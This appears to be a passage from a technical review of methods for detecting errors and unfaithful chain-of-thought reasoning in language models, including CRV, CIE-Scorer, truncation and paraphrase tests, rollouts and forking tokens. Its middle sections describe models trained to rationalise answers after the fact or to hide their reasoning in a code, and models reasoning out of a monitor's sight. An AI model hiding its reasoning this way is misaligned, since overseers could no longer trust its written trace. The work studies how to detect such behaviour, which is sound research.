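Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether wrong steps have recognisably different graphs. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), works as follows:

1. Train a transcoder for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and put it in place of the feed-forward part. Each has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at once.
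2. Build an attribution graph for each step of a trace, working backwards from the model's prediction at the step's last token.
3. Keep the most influential parts and summarise them in a list of numbers, such as the entropy of the prediction, the strength of the active features, how many are active in each layer, and how densely the points connect.
4. Train a classifier to tell right steps from wrong ones using these numbers.

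They used Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and the school problems in GSM8K. They discarded everything after the first error in each trace, so every wrong step in their data is a first invalid step. These are the AUROCs for single steps:

| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRV | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Probability of the likeliest token | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Energy (from the raw token scores) | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
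| Chain-of-Embedding, two versions | 0.53, 0.51 | 0.58, 0.69 | 0.52, 0.54 |
| CoT-Kinetics | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Linear probe | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Small neural-network probe | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

CRV did best on all three tasks, but a better probe might have narrowed its lead. On Boolean expressions and GSM8K, both probes did best in validation with layer 0, which holds the token vectors before the network has processed them. Averaged over a step, these vectors show only which tokens it contains, so a probe could not distinguish 98 − 15 = 83 from 15 − 98 = 83. Zhao and colleagues picked the layer on a small validation set, and with so few wrong steps, the choice may have been mostly due to noise.

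The transcoder features seem to contain useful information. A plain logistic regression on the same graph statistics scored 0.76, 0.90 and 0.74, so the result doesn't depend on a complicated classifier. Subhnil and colleagues also classified failure types better from transcoder activations than from hidden states, though they didn't test whether a random encoding of the same width would have helped as much.

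It is less clear what the graph captures. A graph traced from the end of a step explains how the model chose the next token, when any error in the step is already in the text. CRV may therefore detect the model's reaction to the error as well as its cause. When Zhao and colleagues traced the graph from the end of the previous step instead, the AUROC fell to 0.69 on Boolean expressions and 0.86 on arithmetic, and stayed at 0.70 on GSM8K. The 0.86 is better evidence that something in the computation precedes the error, because the model had not yet written the faulty step.

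Some of that score could still come from the size of the problem. Llama got 95% of arithmetic expressions with three operators right but only 53% of those with ten, and a longer text gives the graph more tokens and features. CRV kept its lead when the researchers compared expressions with the same number of operators, so size can't explain the whole score. They didn't compare CRV with a rule based on the step's position, so position is also worth ruling out as an explanation.

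### The shape of the graph

Zhao and colleagues describe their results as evidence of a "structural fingerprint" of error, but the shape of the graph contributed least to detecting errors. On arithmetic, removing the statistics on density, hubs and paths lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.91, while removing those on feature activation and influence lowered it to 0.88. These groups overlap, so the test understates what each contributes. Still, CRV seems to depend more on which features are active, and how strongly, than on how they connect.

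They also plotted all the steps in two dimensions and found a region containing only correct steps, which they call a "zone of computational integrity". Correct steps outnumber wrong ones by at least 14 to 1 in their data, so a sparse region could easily contain no wrong steps by chance.

The graph's shape may matter more in other tasks. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers per dataset from models that answer using retrieved documents. Right answers had deep, densely connected graphs, while wrong ones had shallow, sparse graphs in which a few points dominated. Unlike a single sum, answering from documents often requires combining evidence from several places.

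A graph can also suggest that the written steps had little to do with an error. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) found that, in one wrong answer to a MATH problem, the model's preference for the wrong token came overwhelmingly from internal biases, especially the marker at the start of the text, rather than from the reasoning. This is a single example, though, and models often direct spare attention to the first token, so a large contribution from it is hard to interpret.

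### False alarms and new tasks

Wrong steps are rare in CRV's data, and this makes its flags much less useful than the AUROC suggests. The last row below follows from the other figures by the precision formula in the first section:

| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that are wrong (%) | 0.2 | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (%) | 1.0 | 28.9 | 14.3 |
| Right steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of wrong ones (%) | 79 | 37 | 80 |
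| Precision at that setting (%) | 0.2 | 3 | 8 |

On arithmetic, catching 95% of the errors produces about 32 false alarms for each error caught. On the other two tasks, the flags at this setting are barely better than picking steps at random. The Boolean results are also uncertain, because the test set contains only about 50 or 60 wrong steps.

False alarms also make errors harder to locate. Suppose the error is in step 4 and someone takes the first flagged step as its location. If flags on correct steps are independent, the chance that CRV passes the first three steps and flags the fourth is 0.63³ × 0.95, or about 24%, even on arithmetic. A higher cut-off would produce fewer false alarms but miss more errors. Zhao and colleagues report how well CRV separates correct steps from incorrect ones, but not how often it finds the faulty step in a trace.

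The classifier also needs labelled steps from the task at hand:

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Best other method | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Only one of the six transfers to a new task, from arithmetic to Boolean expressions, beat the best of the other methods. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave different patterns. That may be true, but the same results could arise if the errors looked alike and the ordinary steps differed. For example, a cut-off for the number of active features that suits short sums may be wrong for word problems, even if errors look the same in both.

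CRV also takes far too much compute for routine use. The researchers trained the transcoders on 10 billion tokens with 32 high-end GPUs, and each step needs its own graph. They present the method as a scientific instrument rather than a practical checker.

The CRV experiments excluded models trained for long reasoning because searching and backtracking would make single steps harder to study. It is therefore unknown whether CRV works on the traces that current models produce. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds attribution graphs for reasoning models, but these show how a model's computation differs from that of its base model, not whether a step is right.

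### Correcting a step by changing one feature

The strongest argument for circuit analysis is that it may show what to change. Zhao and colleagues tried this on two arithmetic errors.

In 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly worked out 5 + 9 = 14 but then wrote 7 × 14 = 98, multiplying before it had added the 7 inside the brackets. CRV flagged this step, whose graph contained a very active feature in the last layer that the researchers associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147.

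When evaluating −(5 + 4 × 9), the model correctly reached 41 but then wrote −1 − 41 = −42. The researchers thought it had failed to treat the minus sign as multiplication by −1. They amplified a multiplication feature, and the model wrote −1 × 41 = −41.

These two cases show that the features influenced which operation the model chose, but not that the statistics CRV uses to detect errors correspond to the causes of errors in general. A last-layer feature acts almost directly on the next-token probabilities, so setting it to zero may have done little more than make the word "Multiply" less likely. Forbidding that word might also have corrected the first trace. The researchers also knew which operation was right, so they knew whether to turn the feature up or down. They don't report how often such edits fail or damage correct steps.

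Yuan and colleagues had much less success with their steering experiments, but they changed a single error direction learned from many traces. At best, such a direction represents "this answer is probably wrong", which doesn't indicate whether to add or multiply, while a multiplication feature bears directly on that choice.

The two studies also measured success differently. Yuan and colleagues counted right answers across a whole test, while Zhao and colleagues chose individual errors and fitted an edit to each. Their results are therefore compatible. Repairing errors through more specific features may still be possible despite the failed steering, but two hand-picked repairs don't show that it would raise overall accuracy. A fair test would choose the feature by a fixed rule, edit it in many right and wrong steps, and compare the results with sampling each step again.

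### A consistency check inside the model

Circuit analysis has also suggested why models overlook some of their own errors. *The Validation Gap* (2025) studied how models detect mistakes in short arithmetic solutions and found attention heads, which it calls *consistency heads*, that respond to whether the numbers in a solution match on the surface. If a solution states that 12 × 8 = 98, a final answer of 96 pens doesn't match that result, but a final answer of 98 pens does, even though the multiplication is wrong.

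All the models tested had significant difficulty with errors of this second kind. To check whether the heads were responsible, the researchers ran a model on a solution with the same wrong number in both places. They replaced the activity of six heads with the same heads' activity on a solution where only the calculation was wrong, an error the model could detect. They concluded that these heads govern the detection of arithmetic errors.

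This would mean that the models check a sum partly by comparing numbers in the text instead of recalculating it. Like a coherence measure that compares the steps of one trace, they would then miss errors that are consistent across the steps, and asking them to review their work would do little to catch those errors.

### Comparing the circuit with the written reasoning

A trace can also mislead without containing a wrong step, if the model reached its answer by some other route. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, try to detect this by comparing a model's circuits with its written reasoning. Their method, CIE-Scorer, has four stages:

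1. In each sentence, it selects a few important tokens. It looks for tokens with high entropy whose replacement changes the rest of the sentence and the model's later predictions.
2. It builds a small attribution graph around those tokens, which a neural network turns into one vector per sentence. These vectors form the "internal" side.
3. For the "external" side, it averages the model's hidden states over each sentence at layer 15.
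4. It links the sentences on each side, in order and by similarity, and measures how far apart the two resulting graphs are.

The distance comes from the best way of matching the sentences on one side to those on the other:

score = minimum of [α × difference in links + (1 − α) × difference in content]

With α = 0.5, a difference in links of 0.2 and a difference in content of 1.0 give a score of 0.6. Shen and colleagues train the system on labelled traces so that faithful ones get low scores and unfaithful ones get scores above a set margin. Traces that score above a cut-off count as unfaithful.

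Despite its name, the external side also consists of hidden states, not the text itself. Because training pushes the two sides apart for unfaithful traces, a high score is not direct evidence that the text and the computation differ. CIE-Scorer is best understood as a trained classifier that uses circuits as part of its input.

Shen and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B's traces from four sets of questions. Each cell gives accuracy and then F1, in percent:

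| Questions | CIE-Scorer | CRV | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA (logic) | 69.0, 60.8 | Out of memory | 52.9, 59.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 78.0, 71.5 | 68.0, 66.7 | 61.1, 67.3 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 77.0, 72.8 | 63.0, 62.8 | 73.7, 70.3 |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 78.0, 79.7 | Out of memory | 70.2, 69.2 |

CIE-Scorer also beat five text-based tests that alter the reasoning or the question, the best of which reached 46% to 72% accuracy. Its lead over the strongest rival on each dataset was 3.3 to 11.5 points in accuracy but only 1.4 to 4.2 points in F1. The test sets also seem small, so the smaller leads could easily be chance. The text-based methods' accuracies on TruthfulQA are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests a test set of 90 traces, where a ten-point lead would be nine traces.

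The labels are another weakness. Human annotators judged whether a trace was unfaithful from signs they could observe, such as steps that seem to justify an answer chosen beforehand. Nobody knows how the model reached each answer. A high score therefore shows that CIE-Scorer's results match the annotators' labels, and the annotators might have mistaken a clumsy explanation for an unfaithful one.

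By selecting which tokens to trace, CIE-Scorer traced 62% to 69% fewer than CRV and roughly halved peak memory. It also ran 68% faster on TruthfulQA and 47% faster on AQuA, the two datasets CRV could handle. Its average accuracy fell from 75.5% to 65.5% when it selected tokens by entropy alone. Transfer between subjects was mixed. A version trained on biomedicine did as well on LogicQA as one trained on LogicQA, but most transfers to or from algebra kept less than half of the F1.

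The two parts of the score may help distinguish kinds of unfaithful reasoning. Shen and colleagues found that reasoning written to justify a ready-made answer correlated more with differences in content (0.58) than in links (0.22). Chains whose steps looked plausible but didn't properly connect to the question or answer correlated more with differences in links (0.61) than in content (0.24). This result is more informative than the higher overall scores because the training labels did not separate the two kinds.

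CIE-Scorer gives one score per trace, but it also matches sentences to circuits, which could in principle locate a problem. In an example of a faithful trace, each sentence matched mainly its own circuit, while in an unfaithful one the matches were shifted and spread out. Shen and colleagues tested only how well the method classifies whole traces, not whether the text departs from the computation at badly matched sentences.

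## Comparison with behavioural tests that edit, cut short or restart the reasoning

Circuit analysis requires the model's weights and a lot of compute. Behavioural tests are simpler because they only involve changing the text and observing the answer. If a model still answers 28 after someone deletes step 1 of the pens trace, step 1 probably didn't cause that answer. Some of these tests also use the probability of the answer, but none uses hidden states.

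### Cues, cuts and planted mistakes

In one early test, researchers add an irrelevant cue to the question, such as "I think the answer is 28", and check whether the model moves towards that answer without mentioning the cue in its reasoning. According to Liu and colleagues, Miles Turpin and co-workers found in 2023 that models often write plausible reasoning for an answer that a biased question has already determined. This reasoning can be perfectly coherent because the model fits the steps to the answer. The test can detect only the influence of cues that researchers think to add.

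*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Tamera Lanham and co-workers, edited the reasoning instead. In a truncation test, researchers cut the trace short and have the model answer from what is left. In a corruption test, they insert a mistake, in this study one written by another language model. If the answer changes, the model was using the reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) adapted both tests and found that corruption changed the answer much more often when models had split the question into smaller ones.

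An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may not have used the text, or it may have detected the planted mistake and compensated for it.

*LIFT* (2025) gives a formula that turns truncation into a score for each step:

score of step i = ln p(answer | question and all steps) − ln p(answer | question and the steps before i)

A score near zero means that the earlier steps had already settled the answer. Suppose a model would answer 28 with these probabilities if it had to stop early:

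| Text so far | Question only | Step 1 | Steps 1–2 | Steps 1–3 | Steps 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 28 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The scores for steps 1 to 4 are 2.94, 2.25, 1.34 and 0.05. Each score covers a step and everything after it, so a single step contributes the drop from its score to the next. The largest drop is at step 3, where 27.67 makes 28 the obvious answer. But the division in step 3 is correct, and the error is in step 1.

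*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts individual steps and calls the position with the most influence the "reasoning horizon". It uses only traces with correct answers, as such studies often do. This avoids confusing ordinary failures with ignored reasoning, but the results describe only successful reasoning and so don't show where models go wrong.

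### Testing for three kinds of misleading reasoning

Liu and colleagues designed a test for each of the three pathologies in the first section: post-hoc rationalisation, encoded reasoning and internalised reasoning. Let p be the probability of the model's own answer after its original reasoning, and p′ the probability of the same answer after a change. Two of the tests use

score = (ln p − ln p′) / −(ln p + ln p′)

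- *Necessity* tells the model to answer without reasoning. A score near 0 suggests post-hoc rationalisation, because the model didn't need the text.
- *Substantivity* replaces the reasoning with text of the same length about an unrelated task. A score near 0 suggests internalised reasoning, because any text would have done.
- *Paraphrasability* has GPT-4o-mini reword the reasoning, and it reverses the sign of the formula. A score near 0 is healthy, while a negative score suggests that the exact wording carried hidden information.

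If the probability of the model's answer falls from 0.9 to 0.1 without the reasoning, necessity is 0.91. But the formula exaggerates small changes near certainty. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 scores 0.83, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.10 scores 0.54. A model that would have given the same answer 90% of the time without its reasoning can appear to depend heavily on it.

To validate the tests, Liu and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-3-7B-Think to show each pathology on three kinds of puzzle. One version learned to write its reasoning in a code that replaced numbers and key words. Another learned to write reasoning about a different puzzle before giving the right answer. A third had the right answer in its prompt and learned to write reasoning for it.

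As training continued, each score moved away from its starting level for the pathology it was meant to detect. Liu and colleagues plot this using the effect size d (defined in the section on probes). The curves show that the groups separated on average, but not how often a score would classify a single trace correctly. On one puzzle, the signal for encoded reasoning faded late in training. The encoded and internalised versions were hard to train without making them less accurate, which could explain some of the irregularities.

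Two of the three successes were close to guaranteed. In the necessity test for the post-hoc version, the prompt without reasoning still contained the right answer, so the model only had to copy it. In the substantivity test for the internalised version, the model's own reasoning was already irrelevant, so the test replaced one irrelevant text with another. The results show that the scores respond to extreme cases, but not that necessity would detect a model that settles on an answer by itself and then justifies it.

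The encoded version is a more realistic test, because rewording destroys the code. Lanham and co-workers had looked for such codes in an ordinary model by paraphrasing more and more of its reasoning. If the wording had carried a hidden message, the share of samples that reached the original answer should have stayed flat or fallen. On most tasks it rose smoothly, so they found little sign of encoding.

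All three scores apply to a whole trace, as do those from the circuit-based faithfulness test in the previous section. They can suggest that the text is a poor guide to the computation, but they can't locate an error in reasoning that the model never wrote down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes this limit more important.

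### Searching for the step with rollouts

Researchers can also cut a trace and let the model carry on reasoning instead of making it answer at once. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, used such rollouts to find errors by binary search:

1. Cut the wrong trace in the middle and sample k rollouts from that point.
2. If at least one rollout reaches the right answer, search the second half. If none does, search the first half.
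3. Repeat until only one step is left.

They collected over 1.5 million step labels this way, to train models that check reasoning.

In a trace with 32 steps, the search needs five cuts. With eight rollouts per cut, that is 40 rollouts, compared with 256 for eight rollouts after every step. For a trace of M steps and k rollouts per cut, the number grows with k log₂ M instead of kM. The amount of text generated depends on where the search ends. If each rollout is as long as the part of the trace it replaces, the 40 rollouts add up to about eight full traces when the search ends at the last step and 32 when it ends at the first.

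Scoring the rollouts requires the right answer, so this method is not a coherence measure and doesn't work on a problem that nobody has solved. It also relies on the strong assumption, which Luo and colleagues state, that there are no false positives or negatives. This means that at least one rollout must succeed from every point before the error, and none may succeed from any point after it.

The pens trace from the first section violates the second half of this assumption, because some rollouts still succeeded after the faulty multiplication in step 1. None succeeded after step 4, so a binary search would place the error there rather than at step 1.

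False negatives are just as damaging. Suppose the only error in a 32-step trace is in the last step, and the chance of success from every earlier point is 20%. There is a 17% chance that all eight rollouts from any one of those points fail, and if this happens even once, the search moves into the wrong half and can't recover. It makes all five cuts correctly only 40% of the time. If the chance of success at each point is 30%, that figure rises to 74%.

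*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) also warns that counts from a few rollouts are imprecise. It proposes weighting each rollout by its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text was under the model. The weighted estimate is still zero when every rollout fails, so the search can still go wrong when they all fail by chance.

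A success rate that falls and then recovers can mislead the search even with unlimited rollouts. Suppose the rate is 0.75 up to step 13 and drops to zero at step 14, where the model starts a detour. At step 18 the model abandons the detour and the rate returns to 0.5, and at step 27 it falls to zero for good. The search cuts the trace after steps 16, 8, 12, 14 and 13, and identifies step 14, which is 13 steps before the final drop. Step 14 may still be a good place to restart from, since the model did better before the detour, but it isn't the step that finally ruined the trace.

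Subhnil and colleagues avoid this problem by using the best rate from each step onwards, including in their replayed search. But they stopped each rollout after 4,096 tokens, although the original traces could run to about 16,000. A rollout from early in a long trace may therefore have failed only because it reached this limit, which would make some problems look further beyond the model's ability than they were.

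### Where the outcome forks

Researchers can learn from rollouts without knowing the right answer if they record which answers the rollouts reach. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), by Eric Bigelow and colleagues, does this token by token. At each position, the method takes the most probable alternatives to the token the model wrote, samples continuations from each, and weights their final answers by that alternative's probability. A *forking token* is one where the mix of answers changes abruptly.

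The size of the change is the total variation distance, half the sum of the differences between the two mixes:

distance = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Suppose that before the model writes 98, 80% of its continuations end with 27 pens, 10% with 28 pens and 10% with 17 pens. After it writes 98, the shares are 50%, 40% and 10%. The distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3 + 0), or 0.3, so the 98 is a fork.

This is a coherence measure in the sense used here, because it compares the model's own continuations and doesn't use the right answer. It also takes a great deal of computation. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) studied how many samples it needs, using 100 multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters. They drew 200 continuations for each probable token at each position, except with the reasoning model, whose traces are longer, where they resampled at each sentence instead. In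 all, they generated 1.77 billion tokens.

With hundreds of samples, the mix of answers was flat or drifted slowly through most of a trace and changed sharply at a few forks. It jumped around throughout the trace when there were few samples, but this was mostly noise, which shrank with the square root of the number of samples.

The entropy paths in the section on uncertainty call for caution because Zhao and Cochran estimated them from five continuations per step. If each continuation always had an 80% chance of giving one answer and a 20% chance of giving another, all five would agree about a third of the time, and the estimated entropy would be zero. The estimate could then rise at the next step even though the probabilities had not changed.

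To reduce computation, Bigelow and colleagues first detect probable forks, then pool nearby samples between them. For the non-reasoning model, pooling 30 samples at every fourth token was as accurate as taking 3.3 times as many without pooling. Pooling helped less at the forks, and at the largest ones it was slightly less accurate than using the raw data. Wider spacing also misses forks. With 30 samples, the average error close to a fork rose from 0.067 when they sampled every four tokens to 0.159 at every 16.

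A fork can also occur at a correct step, because ruling out a tempting mistake changes the mix of answers too. Without knowing the right answer, a reader can't tell whether a shift towards 28 or a shift towards 27 is the error. The fork shows where to look, but someone still has to check the step.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) resampled sentences instead of tokens in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On average, sentences that made plans or dealt with uncertainty influenced the outcome more than those that calculated or recalled facts, but a wrong multiplication can still decide the outcome of a particular trace. The success rate also rose and fell sharply along the traces. Such swings make a binary search unreliable, although *Forking Fast* suggests that some of them could be noise.

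### Asking a model to find its own error

Asking the model where it went wrong would take much less computation than these tests, but Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, found that the leading models of the time struggled to find mistakes even in clear-cut cases. The models' accuracy improved on all five reasoning tasks when they were told where a mistake was.

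In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) report better results when a model writes its reasoning as separate steps. They had eight open-weight models write one step per paragraph. If the answer was wrong, the model received its own numbered steps, named the first faulty one and restarted its reasoning from just before that step. This could repeat up to ten times. In a second version, the model had to quote the faulty passage instead of naming a step.

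These are the shares of 540 problems that four of the models solved:

| Model | First attempt (%) | Majority of ten samples (%) | Restart from quoted passage (%) | Restart from numbered step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32.4 | 47.8 | 56.5 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 68.0 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.9 | 66.5 | 74.6 | 75.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.8 | 69.8 | 80.0 | 83.3 |

Across all eight models, restarting from a numbered step raised accuracy by 15 to 31 points. But this method uses the answer key, which majority voting doesn't, both to tell the model in the prompt that its answer is wrong and to stop as soon as the answer is right. On a question with four options, random guessing would find the right answer 96% of the time with a first attempt and ten retries. A fairer control would restart from the beginning, or from a random step, with the same number of retries and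 stopping rule. Without that control, the gains don't show how much locating the error helped.

Samanta and colleagues also checked the locations directly by having three Claude models judge where each trace first went wrong. All three agreed on 68% of the traces. If the tested model named that step or an earlier one, the text before the restart was a *clean prefix*, meaning it contained no error. The share of clean prefixes ranged from 36% to 90% with numbered steps and from 17% to 67% with quotes.

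This is a lenient measure, since a model that always named step 1 would score 100%. The larger models did better than this leniency suggests, because their choices clustered around the step the Claude models had picked. The advantage of numbered steps came mostly from avoiding failed quotes. The software couldn't use 26.9% of quoted locations, usually a sign that the quote didn't match the text, compared with 0.8% of numbered ones. Where both formats gave a usable location, models with at least 14 billion parameters named a step after the first error 25% of the time with numbers and 30% with quotes. For smaller models, numbering made no clear difference.

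Restarts from clean prefixes succeeded 2.7 times as often as restarts that kept the error. Some of this gap may reflect difficulty, because easy problems are easier both to check and to solve on another attempt. But there is also a theoretical reason to avoid placing the error too late. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) considers a model that, after each failure, becomes less likely to repeat the step it marked as wrong. If it marks only steps in the second half of an n-step trace, its chance of starting correctly may not have improved even after 2^(n/2) failures. For 32 steps, that is 65,536 failures. This is a worst case, but it shows that more attempts can't make up for always marking a step that comes after the original error.

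### Restarting without the answer key

Samanta and colleagues then removed the answer key, so the models had to check their own answers. With the better of two checking methods, the models flagged 59% of wrong first answers and accepted 89% of right ones. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.4 points for Llama 3 3B to a gain of 22.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B.

Most of that large gain probably didn't come from locating errors. The researchers had GPT-OSS skip its usual reasoning stage, and its first answers averaged only 527 tokens, while the checking used about 10,000 more. The model could therefore have improved just by working on the problem longer. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its solution and rewrites all of it, came within 2.4 points. Restarting at the located error was clearly better than Self-Refine for two of the eight models, by 3.7 points each, and the other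 six comparisons were inconclusive.

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* uses restarts for training, but it includes the control missing above. For each problem, the model makes four fresh attempts and four continuations of a failed attempt, starting just before the step it blames for the failure. Training then reinforces the attempts that did better than the others in their group. The control restarts from a random step instead and is otherwise the same.

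Restarting at the step the model itself located gave the best result on 7 of 10 benchmarks for Qwen2.5-14B and on 6 of 10 for Olmo-3-7B. On programming problems, Olmo learned two to three times as fast as with random restarts. The comparison with random restarts is better evidence that the located steps contain useful information, because the two methods differ only in where they restart.

The benchmark gains are harder to explain, and better mathematical reasoning is unlikely to account for them fully. Both models were trained only on olympiad mathematics, but Qwen's score on such problems went from 26.0% to 25.5%, while its physics score rose from 26.6% to 45.5%, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three runs.

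The locations were only moderately accurate. On programming traces that averaged 17 steps, Claude Opus 4.5 judged that about half of Olmo's choices left a clean prefix, so Olmo often restarted too late even when the failure was known. At least one of four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time from a clean prefix and 16.3% of the time from one that still contained the error.

### Coherent steps without influence, and harmless errors

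Behavioural tests measure whether a step affects the answer, while coherence measures look for disagreement, so they can give different results for the same step. Suppose the pens trace also contained the sentence "There are 3 classes." It agrees with the problem, but deleting it would probably not change the answer. In a post-hoc trace, every step could be consistent in this way without affecting the answer, so checking the steps against each other would not show how the model reached it.

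A step can also be invalid but harmless. If a model writes 12 × 8 = 98 and then corrects itself to 96, a comparison of steps rightly finds a contradiction. But rollouts from after the correction would mostly reach the correct answer, 27, so nothing is left to repair. The error would also be harmless if the model never used the wrong number.

Neither approach detects self-consistent errors. If every sample contains 12 × 8 = 98, rollouts from before and after step 1 all lead to 28, and no fork appears. Checking the rollouts against the answer key would show that the model almost never solves the problem, but wouldn't identify the multiplication as the error.

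For less persistent errors, the two approaches work well together. A comparison with other samples could single out step 1 with little compute, and eight rollouts from just before that step and eight from just after it could then test whether it changed the outcome. This takes 16 rollouts instead of the 40 in the binary search, and it doesn't require knowing the right answer. If seven of the eight rollouts from before step 1 gave 27 and three of the eight from after it did, the step would appear to have changed the outcome. But a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight even if the step had no effect, so it would be worth running more rollouts before drawing that conclusion.
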